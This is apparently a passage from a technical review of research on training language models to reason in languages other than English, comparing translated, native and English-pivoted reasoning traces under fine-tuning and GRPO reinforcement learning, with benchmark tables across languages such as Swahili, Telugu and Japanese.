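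Translated traces may have an advantage because they keep an argument that DeepSeek-R1 worked out in English, where it reasons well. When the researchers force it to think in Telugu, the argument may be worse, and their language check would not catch that. If so, translation should help most in the languages where DeepSeek-R1 is weakest, but the largest advantage was in Chinese, one of the two languages DeepSeek optimised the model for.

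Translation quality might explain part of the pattern, since poor translations may have cancelled out much of the benefit in Marathi and Telugu. Translated traces in those two languages scored only 0.53, compared with 0.62 in Chinese and 0.60 in French, on an automatic scoring model where a perfect translation gets 1. But Thai and Afrikaans traces also scored 0.62, and translation helped far less in those languages than in Chinese. Language fidelity doesn't explain the Chinese result either, because fidelity was slightly higher after training on distilled traces.

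A third option is to mix languages within the trace. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* describes a Korean project in which the model switches between English and Korean, using English as an anchor for the reasoning. The researchers selected 260,000 training examples from an initial pool of 5.79 million Korean questions and 3.7 million traces from a larger Qwen3 model. Mofakhami and colleagues report that the mixed traces worked better than traces entirely in English or entirely in Korean. The method avoids some of the awkwardness of translated traces, but a reader who knows only Korean still can't follow the whole argument.

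### Ten billion tokens per language

The thousand-trace experiment put native reasoning at a disadvantage because the French model learned from only 1,000 traces, while the English-pivoted model it was compared with learned from 20,000.

For a fairer test, Lasbordes and colleagues trained pairs of Qwen3-8B copies. Both copies in a pair trained on questions and answers in the same language, such as French, but one had French reasoning traces and the other had English ones. The researchers used machine translation to adapt examples from an English collection that was about three quarters mathematics and code. Each copy trained on a total of 10 to 11 billion tokens over two passes through the data.

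| Language | English-pivoted, five tests (%) | Native, five tests (%) | Native reasoning gap, five tests (points) | Native reasoning gap, AIME (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 75.0 | 72.4 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| German | 75.7 | 72.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| Spanish | 74.3 | 72.4 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Chinese | 73.9 | 70.8 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Swahili | 70.5 | 67.0 | 3.5 | 12.0 |

The gaps of 1.9 to 3.5 points are much smaller than those in earlier studies, partly because of the choice of tests. The native copies did nearly as well as the copies that reasoned in English on school mathematics, general knowledge and programming, which need shorter arguments than AIME. On school mathematics, the Swahili copy that reasoned in Swahili beat the one that reasoned in English by 93.2 to 89.7 percent.

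AIME allows a better comparison with the earlier work, since Barua and colleagues' scores imply a French gap of about 17 points on it. Much more native-language training cut that gap by more than half but did not eliminate it. The 12-point gap in Swahili is too large to be random variation between runs, because each copy attempted the 60 problems 30 times.

### What more traces add

Lasbordes and colleagues also trained native copies on smaller budgets. The averages from these runs are lower than those in the main comparison, even at the largest budget, so the trends are more informative than the exact scores.

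| Training tokens | English (%) | French (%) | Swahili (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 62.6 | 57.5 | 38.7 |
| 1 billion | 68.4 | 63.7 | 53.8 |
| 10 billion | 71.5 | 67.3 | 60.4 |

Accuracy was still rising in every language at the largest budget. French stayed 4 or 5 points behind English throughout, so the extra traces seem mainly to have improved reasoning in general. The gap between Swahili and English, however, fell from 24 points to 11, which suggests that the model also learned something about Swahili from the Swahili traces.

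That fits the foundation view better than the common-core view, at least for a language with little pretraining text. If the common-core view were right, a modest number of examples should have been enough to connect Swahili to a reasoning ability the model already had.

The remaining gap may overstate the difficulty of reasoning in Swahili. Lasbordes and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound, because errors in the machine translation mostly affect the native traces. They also dropped every example longer than about 32,000 tokens. Examples were about 50% longer in Swahili than in English, so the native Swahili model was trained on 401,000 different examples and the English-pivoted model on 468,000.

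The missing examples were probably mostly mathematics. In English, the mathematics examples averaged 19,000 tokens and the code examples 7,000, so translation into Swahili would push many more of the mathematics ones past the limit. The native copy may therefore have been trained on fewer of the long arguments that AIME requires. Lasbordes and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with only the examples that fit in both versions.

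Collecting this much data is expensive. Translation took about 750 GPU-hours per billion tokens, or several thousand for each language.

### What the Swahili copies learned

A third model, the English copy, helps show where the Swahili gains came from. Its fine-tuning data contained no Swahili, and it reasoned in English on the Swahili tests.

| Test in Swahili | English-only fine-tuning (%) | Swahili questions, English traces (%) | Swahili questions, Swahili traces (%) |
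|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 35.9 | 89.7 | 93.2 |
| General knowledge | 33.9 | 66.0 | 62.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 36.8 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 24.8 | 59.7 | 47.7 |
| Programming | 58.4 | 84.5 | 82.7 |
| Average | 38.0 | 70.5 | 67.0 |

Adding Swahili questions and answers while keeping the reasoning traces in English raised the average by almost 33 points. Putting the traces into Swahili as well lowered it by 3.5 points. Most of the gain therefore came without any reasoning in Swahili.

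The model seems to have learned to read Swahili problems. The training loss covered only the English traces, not the Swahili questions, but predicting a trace well required working out what the question meant. Each of the nearly half a million examples was therefore partly a translation exercise.

Better reading may not explain all of the difference. On school mathematics in Chinese, the English copy scored only 76.0 percent, while the copy trained on Chinese questions with English traces scored 94.8, even though a Qwen model should have little trouble understanding Chinese arithmetic problems. The test instructions, including how to present the answer, were also in Chinese, so the English copy may have lost some points for the form of its answers. The same could have happened in Swahili.

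In French, German and Spanish, adding questions in the language raised scores by at most 2 points. A French speaker who cares only about the answer would have done better with the English copy, which averaged 74.3 percent, than with the copy that reasons in French. For a Swahili speaker, training on Swahili questions makes a very large difference, but the main benefit of Swahili traces is that the speaker can read them.

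Some of the improvement from a thousand native traces may also have come from the model getting better at understanding questions in the language, because each trace was paired with one. Barua and colleagues did not train a copy of the model on questions in the language with English traces for comparison.

### Forty-five languages at once

Training a separate model for every language is impractical, and none of these experiments shows whether languages help one another during fine-tuning. Mofakhami and colleagues trained one 3.35-billion-parameter model, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, to reason in 45 languages. Its training data has three parts.

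| Data | Amount | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| English reasoning | About 2.2 million examples | Solving problems |
| Multilingual reasoning | Up to about 5,000 translated examples in most of 44 languages | Writing the trace in the user's language |
| Multilingual examples without reasoning | About 4.9 million in 67 languages | Following instructions and answering in the user's language |

The examples without reasoning contain an empty trace followed by the answer. Every training batch mixes all three kinds of data. After training on English reasoning data alone, the model wrote 12.8 percent of its traces in the user's language. Adding the multilingual traces raised this to 86.1 percent.

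Mofakhami and colleagues tested the finished model on six benchmarks covering 60 languages, and its language fidelity in languages other than English averaged 94 to 98 percent on each. To measure how reasoning in the user's language affected accuracy, they trained a second model on the same data with all the reasoning traces in English. On five of the benchmarks, which include school mathematics, common sense and open-ended writing, the multilingual reasoner's accuracy was at most 2 or 3 points lower than the English reasoner's. On the three harder levels of PolyMath, the multilingual reasoner scored 11.1 percent and the English reasoner scored 18.6. As in the larger Qwen experiment, reasoning in the user's language substantially reduced accuracy only on hard mathematics.

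### Languages with no reasoning traces

Eighteen of the 60 test languages had no reasoning traces in the training data. To see how native reasoning spreads to such languages, Mofakhami and colleagues trained experimental models of the same size on English plus one, two or ten other languages. The table shows the models' language fidelity in languages that had no traces in their training data.

| Benchmark | One added language (%) | Two (%) | Ten (%) |
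|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14 | 35 | 60 |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 19 | 21 | 42 |
| Following instructions | 10 | 13 | 16 |

Accuracy stayed about the same in English and in the other languages. The model appears to have learned a general tendency to reason in the language of the question, and more examples made that tendency easier to extend. But it transferred poorly to instruction-following tasks, even with ten languages.

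Ordinary examples without reasoning helped more. In another experiment, raising their share of the training data from zero to 10 percent increased fidelity on school mathematics from 46 to 89 percent in languages without traces, and accuracy also rose. The best share was 20 to 30 percent. At around 40 percent, the model began to answer without reasoning first.

Tiny Aya already supported these languages before fine-tuning, and they appeared in the examples without reasoning. The result shows that a model can extend native reasoning to a language it already supports, but not that fine-tuning can teach it a new one.

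Mixing the data from the start also worked better than training in stages or merging models. A model trained to reason first in English and then in the other languages kept to those languages well but lost accuracy. Averaging the parameters of separately trained models preserved accuracy, but the merged model went back to reasoning in English. Replacing only the middle layers, as in Layer Swap, avoids this return to English.

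### Why mathematics still depended on English data

Mofakhami and colleagues next varied the amount of English reasoning data, starting from none. Adding more greatly improved performance in mathematics, especially on PolyMath, but barely changed how often the model reasoned in the user's language. On open-ended tasks, a tenth of the English data worked as well as all of it.

The researchers conclude that English data provides the "backbone" for mathematics. The quantity of that data may matter more than its language. The multilingual traces, at about 5,000 per language, total over 200,000, a tenth of the English total, and many of the added English traces were longer. Solving hard problems probably requires practice on many other hard problems, and the English data provided that practice. To show that English itself matters, the researchers would have to replace the English examples with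 an equal number of translated ones.

A comparison with Qwen3.5-4B also suggests that the language of the traces matters less for mathematics than the strength of the underlying training. Mofakhami and colleagues describe this model as trained only on English reasoning. When they began its traces with a phrase in the user's language, it solved 27.6 percent of the harder PolyMath problems, with 88 percent fidelity. It scored more than twice as high as Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, which was trained on native reasoning in 45 languages but without reinforcement learning.

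The advantage disappeared in languages with little text. Averaged over the benchmarks that covered each language, Qwen3.5-4B led by 61.5 to 58.8 percent in the best-resourced group of languages but trailed by more than 25 points in the worst-resourced group, which includes Swahili, Yoruba and Khmer. Its traces in those languages were also much longer and often repetitive. Strong English training evidently carried over only where the model could keep writing coherently.

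*ReasonXL* (Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues, 2026) offers a more optimistic view of how much native reasoning reduces performance. Gurgurov and colleagues used fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to make SmolLM3-3B reason in five European languages, and according to the paper's subtitle, the language shifted "without sacrificing performance". They also found that teaching the model to reason in one language largely preserved its performance in others, which is consistent with the Tiny Aya results.

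Lasbordes and colleagues object that *ReasonXL* compares each trained model with the model it started from, so general gains in reasoning from the extra training could hide a loss from changing the language. They trained a matched French pair from the base version of SmolLM3-3B and found a modest loss of 4.5 percentage points. The native copy solved 27.2 percent of the AIME problems, and the English-pivoted copy solved 31.7 percent.

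### Creating an ability or bringing it out

The experiments with few traces suggest that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already has. A thousand traces contain too little Telugu to teach the language, yet they raised accuracy on competition problems from 4 to 15 percent. Native reasoning also spread to languages with no traces in the fine-tuning data.

At 10 billion tokens, some of the steady improvement may come from learning Swahili rather than from learning to reason in it. The native Swahili copy was trained on about 5 billion different tokens, mostly in Swahili. The Qwen Team has not published how much Swahili was in Qwen3's pretraining data, but if the share was the same as PaLM's 0.005 percent, it would come to 1.8 billion tokens. The real share may well be higher, but fine-tuning at this scale could still have supplied about as much Swahili as pretraining did.

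The base models, Qwen3 and Tiny Aya, had both been through broad multilingual pretraining, so it is unclear from these results how far fine-tuning would close the gap without it.

Olmo3-7B-Instruct, a mainly English model, comes closest to being an exception. Barua and colleagues repeated the thousand-trace experiment on it, and the table gives average native accuracy across the non-English languages.

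| Model and test | 1,000 English traces (%) | 1,000 translated traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 33.4 | 78.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 35.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MMLU-ProX | 24.3 | 45.5 |
| Olmo3-7B-Instruct, MMLU-ProX | 14.0 | 15.2 |

After training on English traces, Qwen3 and Olmo scored almost equally well on MATH-500, both in English and in the other languages. The same thousand problems, with traces translated into the test language, then helped Qwen3 nearly three times as much as Olmo. This would be expected if native traces mainly help a model use what it already learned in pretraining. On MMLU-ProX, Olmo's scores in Marathi and Telugu fell, and they were at or below chance both before and after.

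The comparison is confounded because Olmo had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen3-8B-Base had not. A better test would be to fine-tune two base models on the 10 billion Swahili tokens, with the models differing only in whether their pretraining included languages other than English. If the English-only model also reached about 67 percent in Swahili, enough fine-tuning could replace multilingual pretraining, at least for one language at a time.

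## What reinforcement learning transfers between languages

In reinforcement learning, unlike fine-tuning, the model learns from reasoning traces it generates itself, so its reasoning language can change without anyone intending it. If that language is unconstrained, the model tends to shift to the one in which it gets the most answers right, which is a clue to where its reasoning ability lies.

### How a reward changes the language

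GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the commonest algorithm, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, give the usual formula:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model attempts a Swahili problem six times. It gets two of three attempts right when it reasons in English and one of three when it reasons in Swahili. The table shows the advantages first with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, then with a bonus of 0.5 added for a correct answer reached in Swahili.

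| Attempts | Reward, correctness only | Advantage | Reward with language bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in English, right | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.69 |
| 1 in English, wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.96 |
| 1 in Swahili, right | 1 | +1 | 1.5 | +1.51 |
| 2 in Swahili, wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.96 |

With the correctness reward alone, the English advantages add up to +1 and the Swahili ones to −1, so training pushes the model towards English even though the reward doesn't depend on language. The bonus shrinks the totals to +0.41 and −0.41 but does not reverse them. For that, the Swahili traces would have to be right more than two-thirds as often as the English ones, and here they are right half as often. Giving the bonus for wrong answers as well would make training favour Swahili, but the model could then earn reward by writing Swahili without solving anything.

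If all six traces were in English, none would earn the bonus, so it would have no effect on the advantages. A reward can't reinforce Swahili reasoning that the model never produces, and it reinforces rare behaviour slowly. If one trace in 40 is in Swahili, only about 18 percent of groups of eight attempts contain a Swahili trace.

### Drifting into English

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) observed this push towards English in practice and named it "Cross-lingual Collapse" in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*. They translated the GSM8K school problems into five languages and trained three small models on them with GRPO, without rewarding any particular language. The table shows accuracy on school problems and the share of words in the language of the question, before and after training.

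| Model | Language | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Words in the language before (%) | Words in the language after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | Korean | 6.6 | 46.5 | 93.7 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Japanese | 56.0 | 62.6 | 97.0 | 96.4 |
| | Thai | 58.3 | 74.6 | 94.2 | 84.1 |
| | Ukrainian | 53.8 | 70.9 | 82.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Thai | 36.6 | 68.3 | 87.2 | 8.3 |
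| | Ukrainian | 34.8 | 39.7 | 98.8 | 99.3 |

OLMo 2, trained mainly on English, switched to English in its runs on all five languages. In the Ukrainian run, Llama switched to English between steps 100 and 250, just as its accuracy jumped.

Park and colleagues link the drift to how little text is available in a language. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama stopped writing in Ukrainian but kept writing in Thai, while Qwen did the opposite. The outcome may depend partly on which traces happen to succeed early in training. Llama also gained 16 points in Thai while still writing mostly in Thai, so a large gain doesn't always require switching to English.

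The researchers then tried to keep Llama writing in Ukrainian by rewarding Ukrainian traces, by making its sampling less varied so that it was less likely to produce English by chance, and by training it on four languages at once. Each method worked but reduced the gain in accuracy.

| Llama 3.2 in Ukrainian | School problems solved (%) | Competition problems solved (%) | Ukrainian words, school problems (%) |
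|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8 | 35.6 | 82.9 |
| Correctness reward only | 70.9 | 47.6 | 0.3 |
| Less varied sampling | 65.6 | 37.4 | 81.2 |
| Four training languages | 63.5 | 33.2 | 79.6 |

On school problems, the models that kept writing in Ukrainian still achieved 10 to 12 points of the 17-point gain. On competition problems, they barely improved, and almost all of the 12-point gain came with the switch to English. Since the training included only school problems, the model could probably already solve many of the competition problems in English. This is good evidence for the common-core view, at least in a small model.

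Harder training problems also caused the drift into English. Qwen2.5 still wrote 94 percent of its words in Korean after 2,000 training steps on Korean school problems. When the training also included harder problems, the share fell to 14.5 percent, and accuracy on competition problems was 46.7 percent instead of 27.1 percent. Some of the accuracy gain must come from practising on harder problems, so it doesn't measure only the benefit of reasoning in English.

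Fan and colleagues saw much the same in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. When given a set of competition problems in Chinese, the model answered 21.0 percent correctly and in Chinese before training, 0.7 percent after plain GRPO, and 24.7 percent after GRPO with a reward for keeping to the language of the question. Averaged over ten languages, the model trained with the language reward got 26.3 percent right in the required language, slightly more than the 23.8 percent the original model got right when answers in any language counted. A model can therefore still improve when trained with a language reward.

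### Learning by trial and by imitation

In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same translated problems. They started from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, which averaged 31.8 percent on MGSM across ten languages.

| Language of the training data | MGSM average after fine-tuning (%) | MGSM average after GRPO (%) |
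|---|---|---|
| English | 45.2 | 62.7 |
| Chinese | 46.9 | 66.0 |
| German | 46.3 | 71.5 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning transfers better between languages than fine-tuning does, and that it works better with non-English data. The second conclusion is surprising for a model trained heavily on English, but the language of the reasoning traces explains much of it. After GRPO on German problems, the model answered none of the German competition questions in German, and the published example is mostly in English. The model trained on English problems answered 96 percent of the same questions in German. It had seen no German questions during GRPO, so the training gave it no incentive to switch to English when answering them.

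| Competition problems (MATH-500) | GRPO on English problems (%) | GRPO on German problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | 62.7 | 62.8 |
| German questions | 50.9 | 60.7 |

The two models did equally well on English questions, where both reasoned in English. German training seems to have helped mainly by teaching the model to reason in English about questions in other languages. But on the easier MGSM problems, the German-trained model also scored higher on English questions (91.0 versus 85.8 percent), so the language of the reasoning isn't the only cause.

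Adding a reward for matching the language of the question cut the German-trained model's average on the competition problems from 61.4 to 52.0 percent. In one question, a bake sale has $15 in costs and sells 54 biscuits at three for a dollar, 20 cupcakes at $2 each and 35 brownies at $1 each. Working in English, the model correctly calculated the profit as 18 + 40 + 35 − 15 = $78. The version trained with the language reward worked in German, added the income up to $91 instead of $93, and answered $76.

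GRPO's advantage over fine-tuning is more robust, since GRPO also won by 21 points when training and test were both in English. But fine-tuning had raised the English score by only about a point, so the model had learned little that it could transfer. The examples it imitated may have suited it badly. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on correct answers written by a GRPO-trained model, it averaged 66.8 percent, against 46.3 with the original German examples and 71.5 with GRPO. Most of GRPO's advantage therefore came from the text the model learned from, which a developer can also use for fine-tuning.

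### What a second language adds

The earlier comparison of English and Russian examples showed that a mixture works better than the same number of English problems. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues also found that training on English alone falls short. They used GRPO to train an instruction-tuned, 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, starting with 1,000 English problems and adding translations of them.

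Adding a second language to English training gave the largest single gain, raising average accuracy on MATH-500 in eleven languages from 54.2 to 57.9 percent. In low-resource languages, accuracy rose from 29.5 to 36.3 percent. Further languages added little, and a curve fitted to the results implies about 59.4 percent with eight. Translations of the same problems helped more than different problems in the second language, which suggests that the model benefits when two questions share a solution. Starting from Chinese gave similar results. A model trained on Chinese problems alone scored 55.0 percent, rising to 58.1 with Russian added.

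The prompts in these tests included an instruction to reason in the language of the question. Yang and colleagues repeated the test without that instruction.

| Training problems | Accuracy when told which language to use (%) | Accuracy when not told (%) | Answers in another language when not told (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.2 | 57.8 | 75.8 |
| English and Russian | 57.9 | 58.4 | 0.4 |

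When the English-trained model could use any language, it was almost as accurate as the bilingual one. Its accuracy fell by 3.6 points when it was told to use the language of the question, and adding Russian to the training removed nearly all of that loss. Adding Russian apparently made the model better at reasoning in the user's language, including many languages besides Russian, without making it much better at mathematics. This agrees with what Mofakhami and colleagues found with fine-tuning.

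The same study asks whether a stronger starting model transfers more of what it learns. Its measure of transfer is

transfer index = relative gain in an unseen language ÷ relative gain in the training language

averaged over several tests. After GRPO on English problems, the instruction-trained model averaged 23.5 percent over four tests, up from 22.5, with an index of 1.23. The plain base model rose from 12.0 to 22.5 percent, with an index of 1.95. A version specialised in mathematics rose from 12.3 to 19.4, with an index of 2.12. So the strongest starting model ended with the highest accuracy and the lowest relative transfer.

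Like English performance recovered, this ratio can make a weak model look better than it is. If training raises English from 50 to 60 percent and Swahili from 5 to 10, the relative gains are 20 and 100 percent and the ratio is 5, although Swahili gained fewer points and is still at 10 percent. Yang and colleagues warn about this and report that their main conclusions held with other measures. The mathematics model's final score is easier to interpret. As in the comparison by Barua and colleagues, extra mathematical training did not give the model better results across languages.

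### Nine models and eleven languages

These studies each cover a few models, but Dobler and colleagues at Apple trained nine for *GRPO Beyond English*, with 1 to 8 billion parameters each: the base and finished versions of Qwen3 at three sizes, two Gemma 3 models and SmolLM3-3B. They trained separate copies in each of the eleven MGSM languages, and others on all eleven.

A program generated the training problems from 62 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, small sudokus, prime factorisation and syllogisms. Another 30 kinds were kept for testing. Puzzles became harder when the model succeeded in more than 70 percent of recent attempts and easier when it succeeded in fewer than 10 percent. This adjustment matters because GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same problem, and there are none when the model always solves it or always fails. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 problems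 per step and eight attempts at each problem.

A correct answer earned the main reward, and the right format and the right language each added half that amount. Some copies of the model earned the language reward for reasoning in English, and others, the native copies, earned it for reasoning in the language of the question. Dobler and colleagues trained native copies only for languages in which the original model already wrote at least 2.5 percent of its traces.

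The rewards had the intended effect on languages seen in training, where copies rewarded for reasoning in English did so in 90.7 percent of traces and copies rewarded for native reasoning used the training language in 94.9 percent. The copies rewarded for English scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher than those rewarded for native reasoning, depending on the model. The difference was largest in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili.

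These gaps are about as small as the ones Lasbordes and colleagues found after fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens. They are averages over many tests, including puzzles that contain little prose, so the losses on long mathematics problems may be larger. The 2.5 percent threshold also excludes the cases where native reasoning would have been hardest to start. Some gaps were much larger than average. For the smallest Gemma model, rewarding English reasoning instead of native reasoning raised school mathematics scores by more than 10 points in Spanish, Thai and Swahili.

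Training a model to reason in one language did not reliably teach it to reason in the language of the question. When a copy trained on a single language was given a question in a language it had not trained on, it reasoned in its training language 51 percent of the time and in the question's language only 35 percent of the time. Copies trained on all eleven languages reasoned in the question's language, even when it was Italian, Korean or Portuguese, which were not in the training data.

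### How far the puzzle skills spread

Training in one language raised scores in all the others. The table shows average gains for the nine models, in percentage points, when training rewarded reasoning in English.

| Training language | English puzzles | French puzzles | Telugu puzzles | Swahili puzzles | Swahili, new kinds of puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 21.8 | 18.9 | 17.3 | 5.9 |
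| Spanish | 24.0 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 18.6 | 5.4 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 20.8 | 31.2 | 20.5 | 6.5 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 19.3 | 18.7 | 32.2 | 7.4 |
| All eleven | 23.8 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 20.7 | 6.2 |

Training in Spanish raised scores on French puzzles almost as much as training in French, which raised them by 25.6 points. Swahili scores depended more on training in Swahili itself, which raised them by 32.2 points, while the next-best single language, Telugu, raised them by 20.5. Model copies trained on all eleven languages gained only 20.7 points in Swahili, even though about one training problem in eleven was in Swahili.

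The models were reasoning mostly in English, so the Swahili training probably improved their understanding of the questions. Much of that improvement may have been specific to the few dozen sentence patterns that these puzzles reuse with different numbers, rather than to Swahili in general. On new kinds of puzzle, training in Swahili beat training in Bengali, the next-best language, by only 0.8 points.

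Training on the puzzles also made the models better at mathematics. Copies of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model solved an average of 83.3 percent of school mathematics problems in their training language and 82.7 percent in other languages, both up about 50 percentage points. On harder problems they solved 21.3 and 21.2 percent, both up about 17 points. The language of the training puzzles hardly mattered, as we would expect if the model uses the same reasoning ability in every language. A model can't learn that much mathematics from mazes and sudokus, so it must mostly have learned to use abilities it already had, including how to present an answer.

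### What training in one language can damage

The finished Qwen3 models, already trained at length in reasoning, got worse at hard mathematics. Averaged over the eleven single-language runs, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 38.7 to 24.6 percent in the language it had trained on, and by 18 points in other languages. Training on English puzzles mostly prevented the decline, while training on all eleven languages was less effective. The models in this comparison were rewarded for reasoning in English, so the cause can't simply be that they were reasoning in a weaker language.

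Training the finished Qwen3 models on Swahili or Telugu also made them much worse at puzzles containing English words in other languages, but not in the language they had trained on. Other single-language runs did not have this effect. Rewarding native reasoning caused further losses in some cases. It made the smaller Gemma model worse at school mathematics when trained in Swahili, and the larger one worse when trained in Bengali. Both improved when English reasoning was rewarded instead.

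This resembles the Basque pretraining experiments, in which a little English text protected abilities unrelated to Basque. Dobler and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from the original model, and think one might have reduced the damage, though perhaps also the gains. They ran each combination only once and with the same settings, so a few of the worst cases may be due to chance or unsuitable settings. The losses on hard mathematics are harder to explain this way because they appeared in all three finished Qwen3 models.

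### Does Japanese reasoning need more Japanese pretraining?

Jinnai claims that Japanese pretraining and a language reward are both necessary, based on an attempt to make the finished Qwen3-8B reason in Japanese. Jinnai briefly fine-tuned the model on Japanese traces, then trained it using GRPO with separate rewards for using the right format, reasoning in Japanese and answering correctly. After 4,000 steps, only 6 of 192 sampled traces (3.1 percent) contained any Japanese, and the count was the same after 15,000 steps. Swallow, a version of the model with continued pretraining on Japanese text, reached 100 percent within a few hundred steps.

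The worked example suggests why the reward failed on Qwen3-8B. The model produced its few Japanese traces only when the instructions asked for an explanation in Japanese. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so the reward had no Japanese traces to reinforce on the other problems, and the few it had elsewhere could do little to make Japanese more likely on them.

But the model may have been able to reason in Japanese even though it didn't usually do so. Dobler and colleagues found that the Qwen3 base models regularly wrote reasoning traces in the language of the question, including Japanese. The finished Qwen3 models rarely did so outside Chinese, although the 8-billion-parameter model also passed the 2.5 percent threshold in German and Russian. The finished models come from those base models, so their later training probably suppressed the behaviour.

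A base model that continues a Japanese question in Japanese may not reason well in the language, but reinforcement learning can reward and build on its Japanese output. Dobler and colleagues rewarded a Qwen3 base model with only 1.7 billion parameters for reasoning in Japanese, and it learned to do so without continued pretraining on Japanese. Its puzzle scores rose by an average of 32.5 points across 14 languages, compared with 34.4 when they rewarded reasoning in English. Lasbordes and colleagues used fine-tuning to teach copies of Qwen3-8B-Base to reason natively in five other languages, also without continued pretraining.

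Continued pretraining is therefore not necessary in general, though it may have made the difference in Jinnai's recipe. Swallow's later training was also different, and it started with an advantage. On Japanese questions, 53 to 73 percent of its traces contained some Japanese, compared with 33 to 43 percent for Qwen3-8B. A single Japanese character was enough to count, so some of those traces may only have quoted the question. Jinnai also stopped the initial fine-tuning early to let GRPO shape the reasoning style. A longer round of fine-tuning might have been enough for Qwen3-8B.

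Other researchers have used different methods to get models to start reasoning in the language of the question. Fan and colleagues added a hint to the prompt, the beginning of a worked solution in that language, and shortened it as training went on. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solved 28.6 percent of competition problems in the right language, compared with 26.3 percent with the language reward alone. In an earlier trial where the hints were not shortened, the model earned more reward during training than with plain GRPO but did worse on the test, where it had no hints. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, found that reinforcement learning alone helped little when a model lacked Korean reasoning ability, so they used fine-tuning to align its internal reasoning with Korean.

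Reasoning entirely in Japanese did not make Jinnai's model more accurate. It roughly matched the models that reasoned in English on most English tests but did worse on Japanese science and mathematics questions. These results may even overstate its relative performance, because every model had to stop after 4,096 tokens and only Jinnai's model had trained under a similar limit. It also scored below Swallow on tests of Japanese moral judgement and cultural bias, possibly because its training concentrated on mathematics and code. About 85 percent of its traces began with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem, which Jinnai attributes to a rule that gave no reward to traces shorter than ten tokens.
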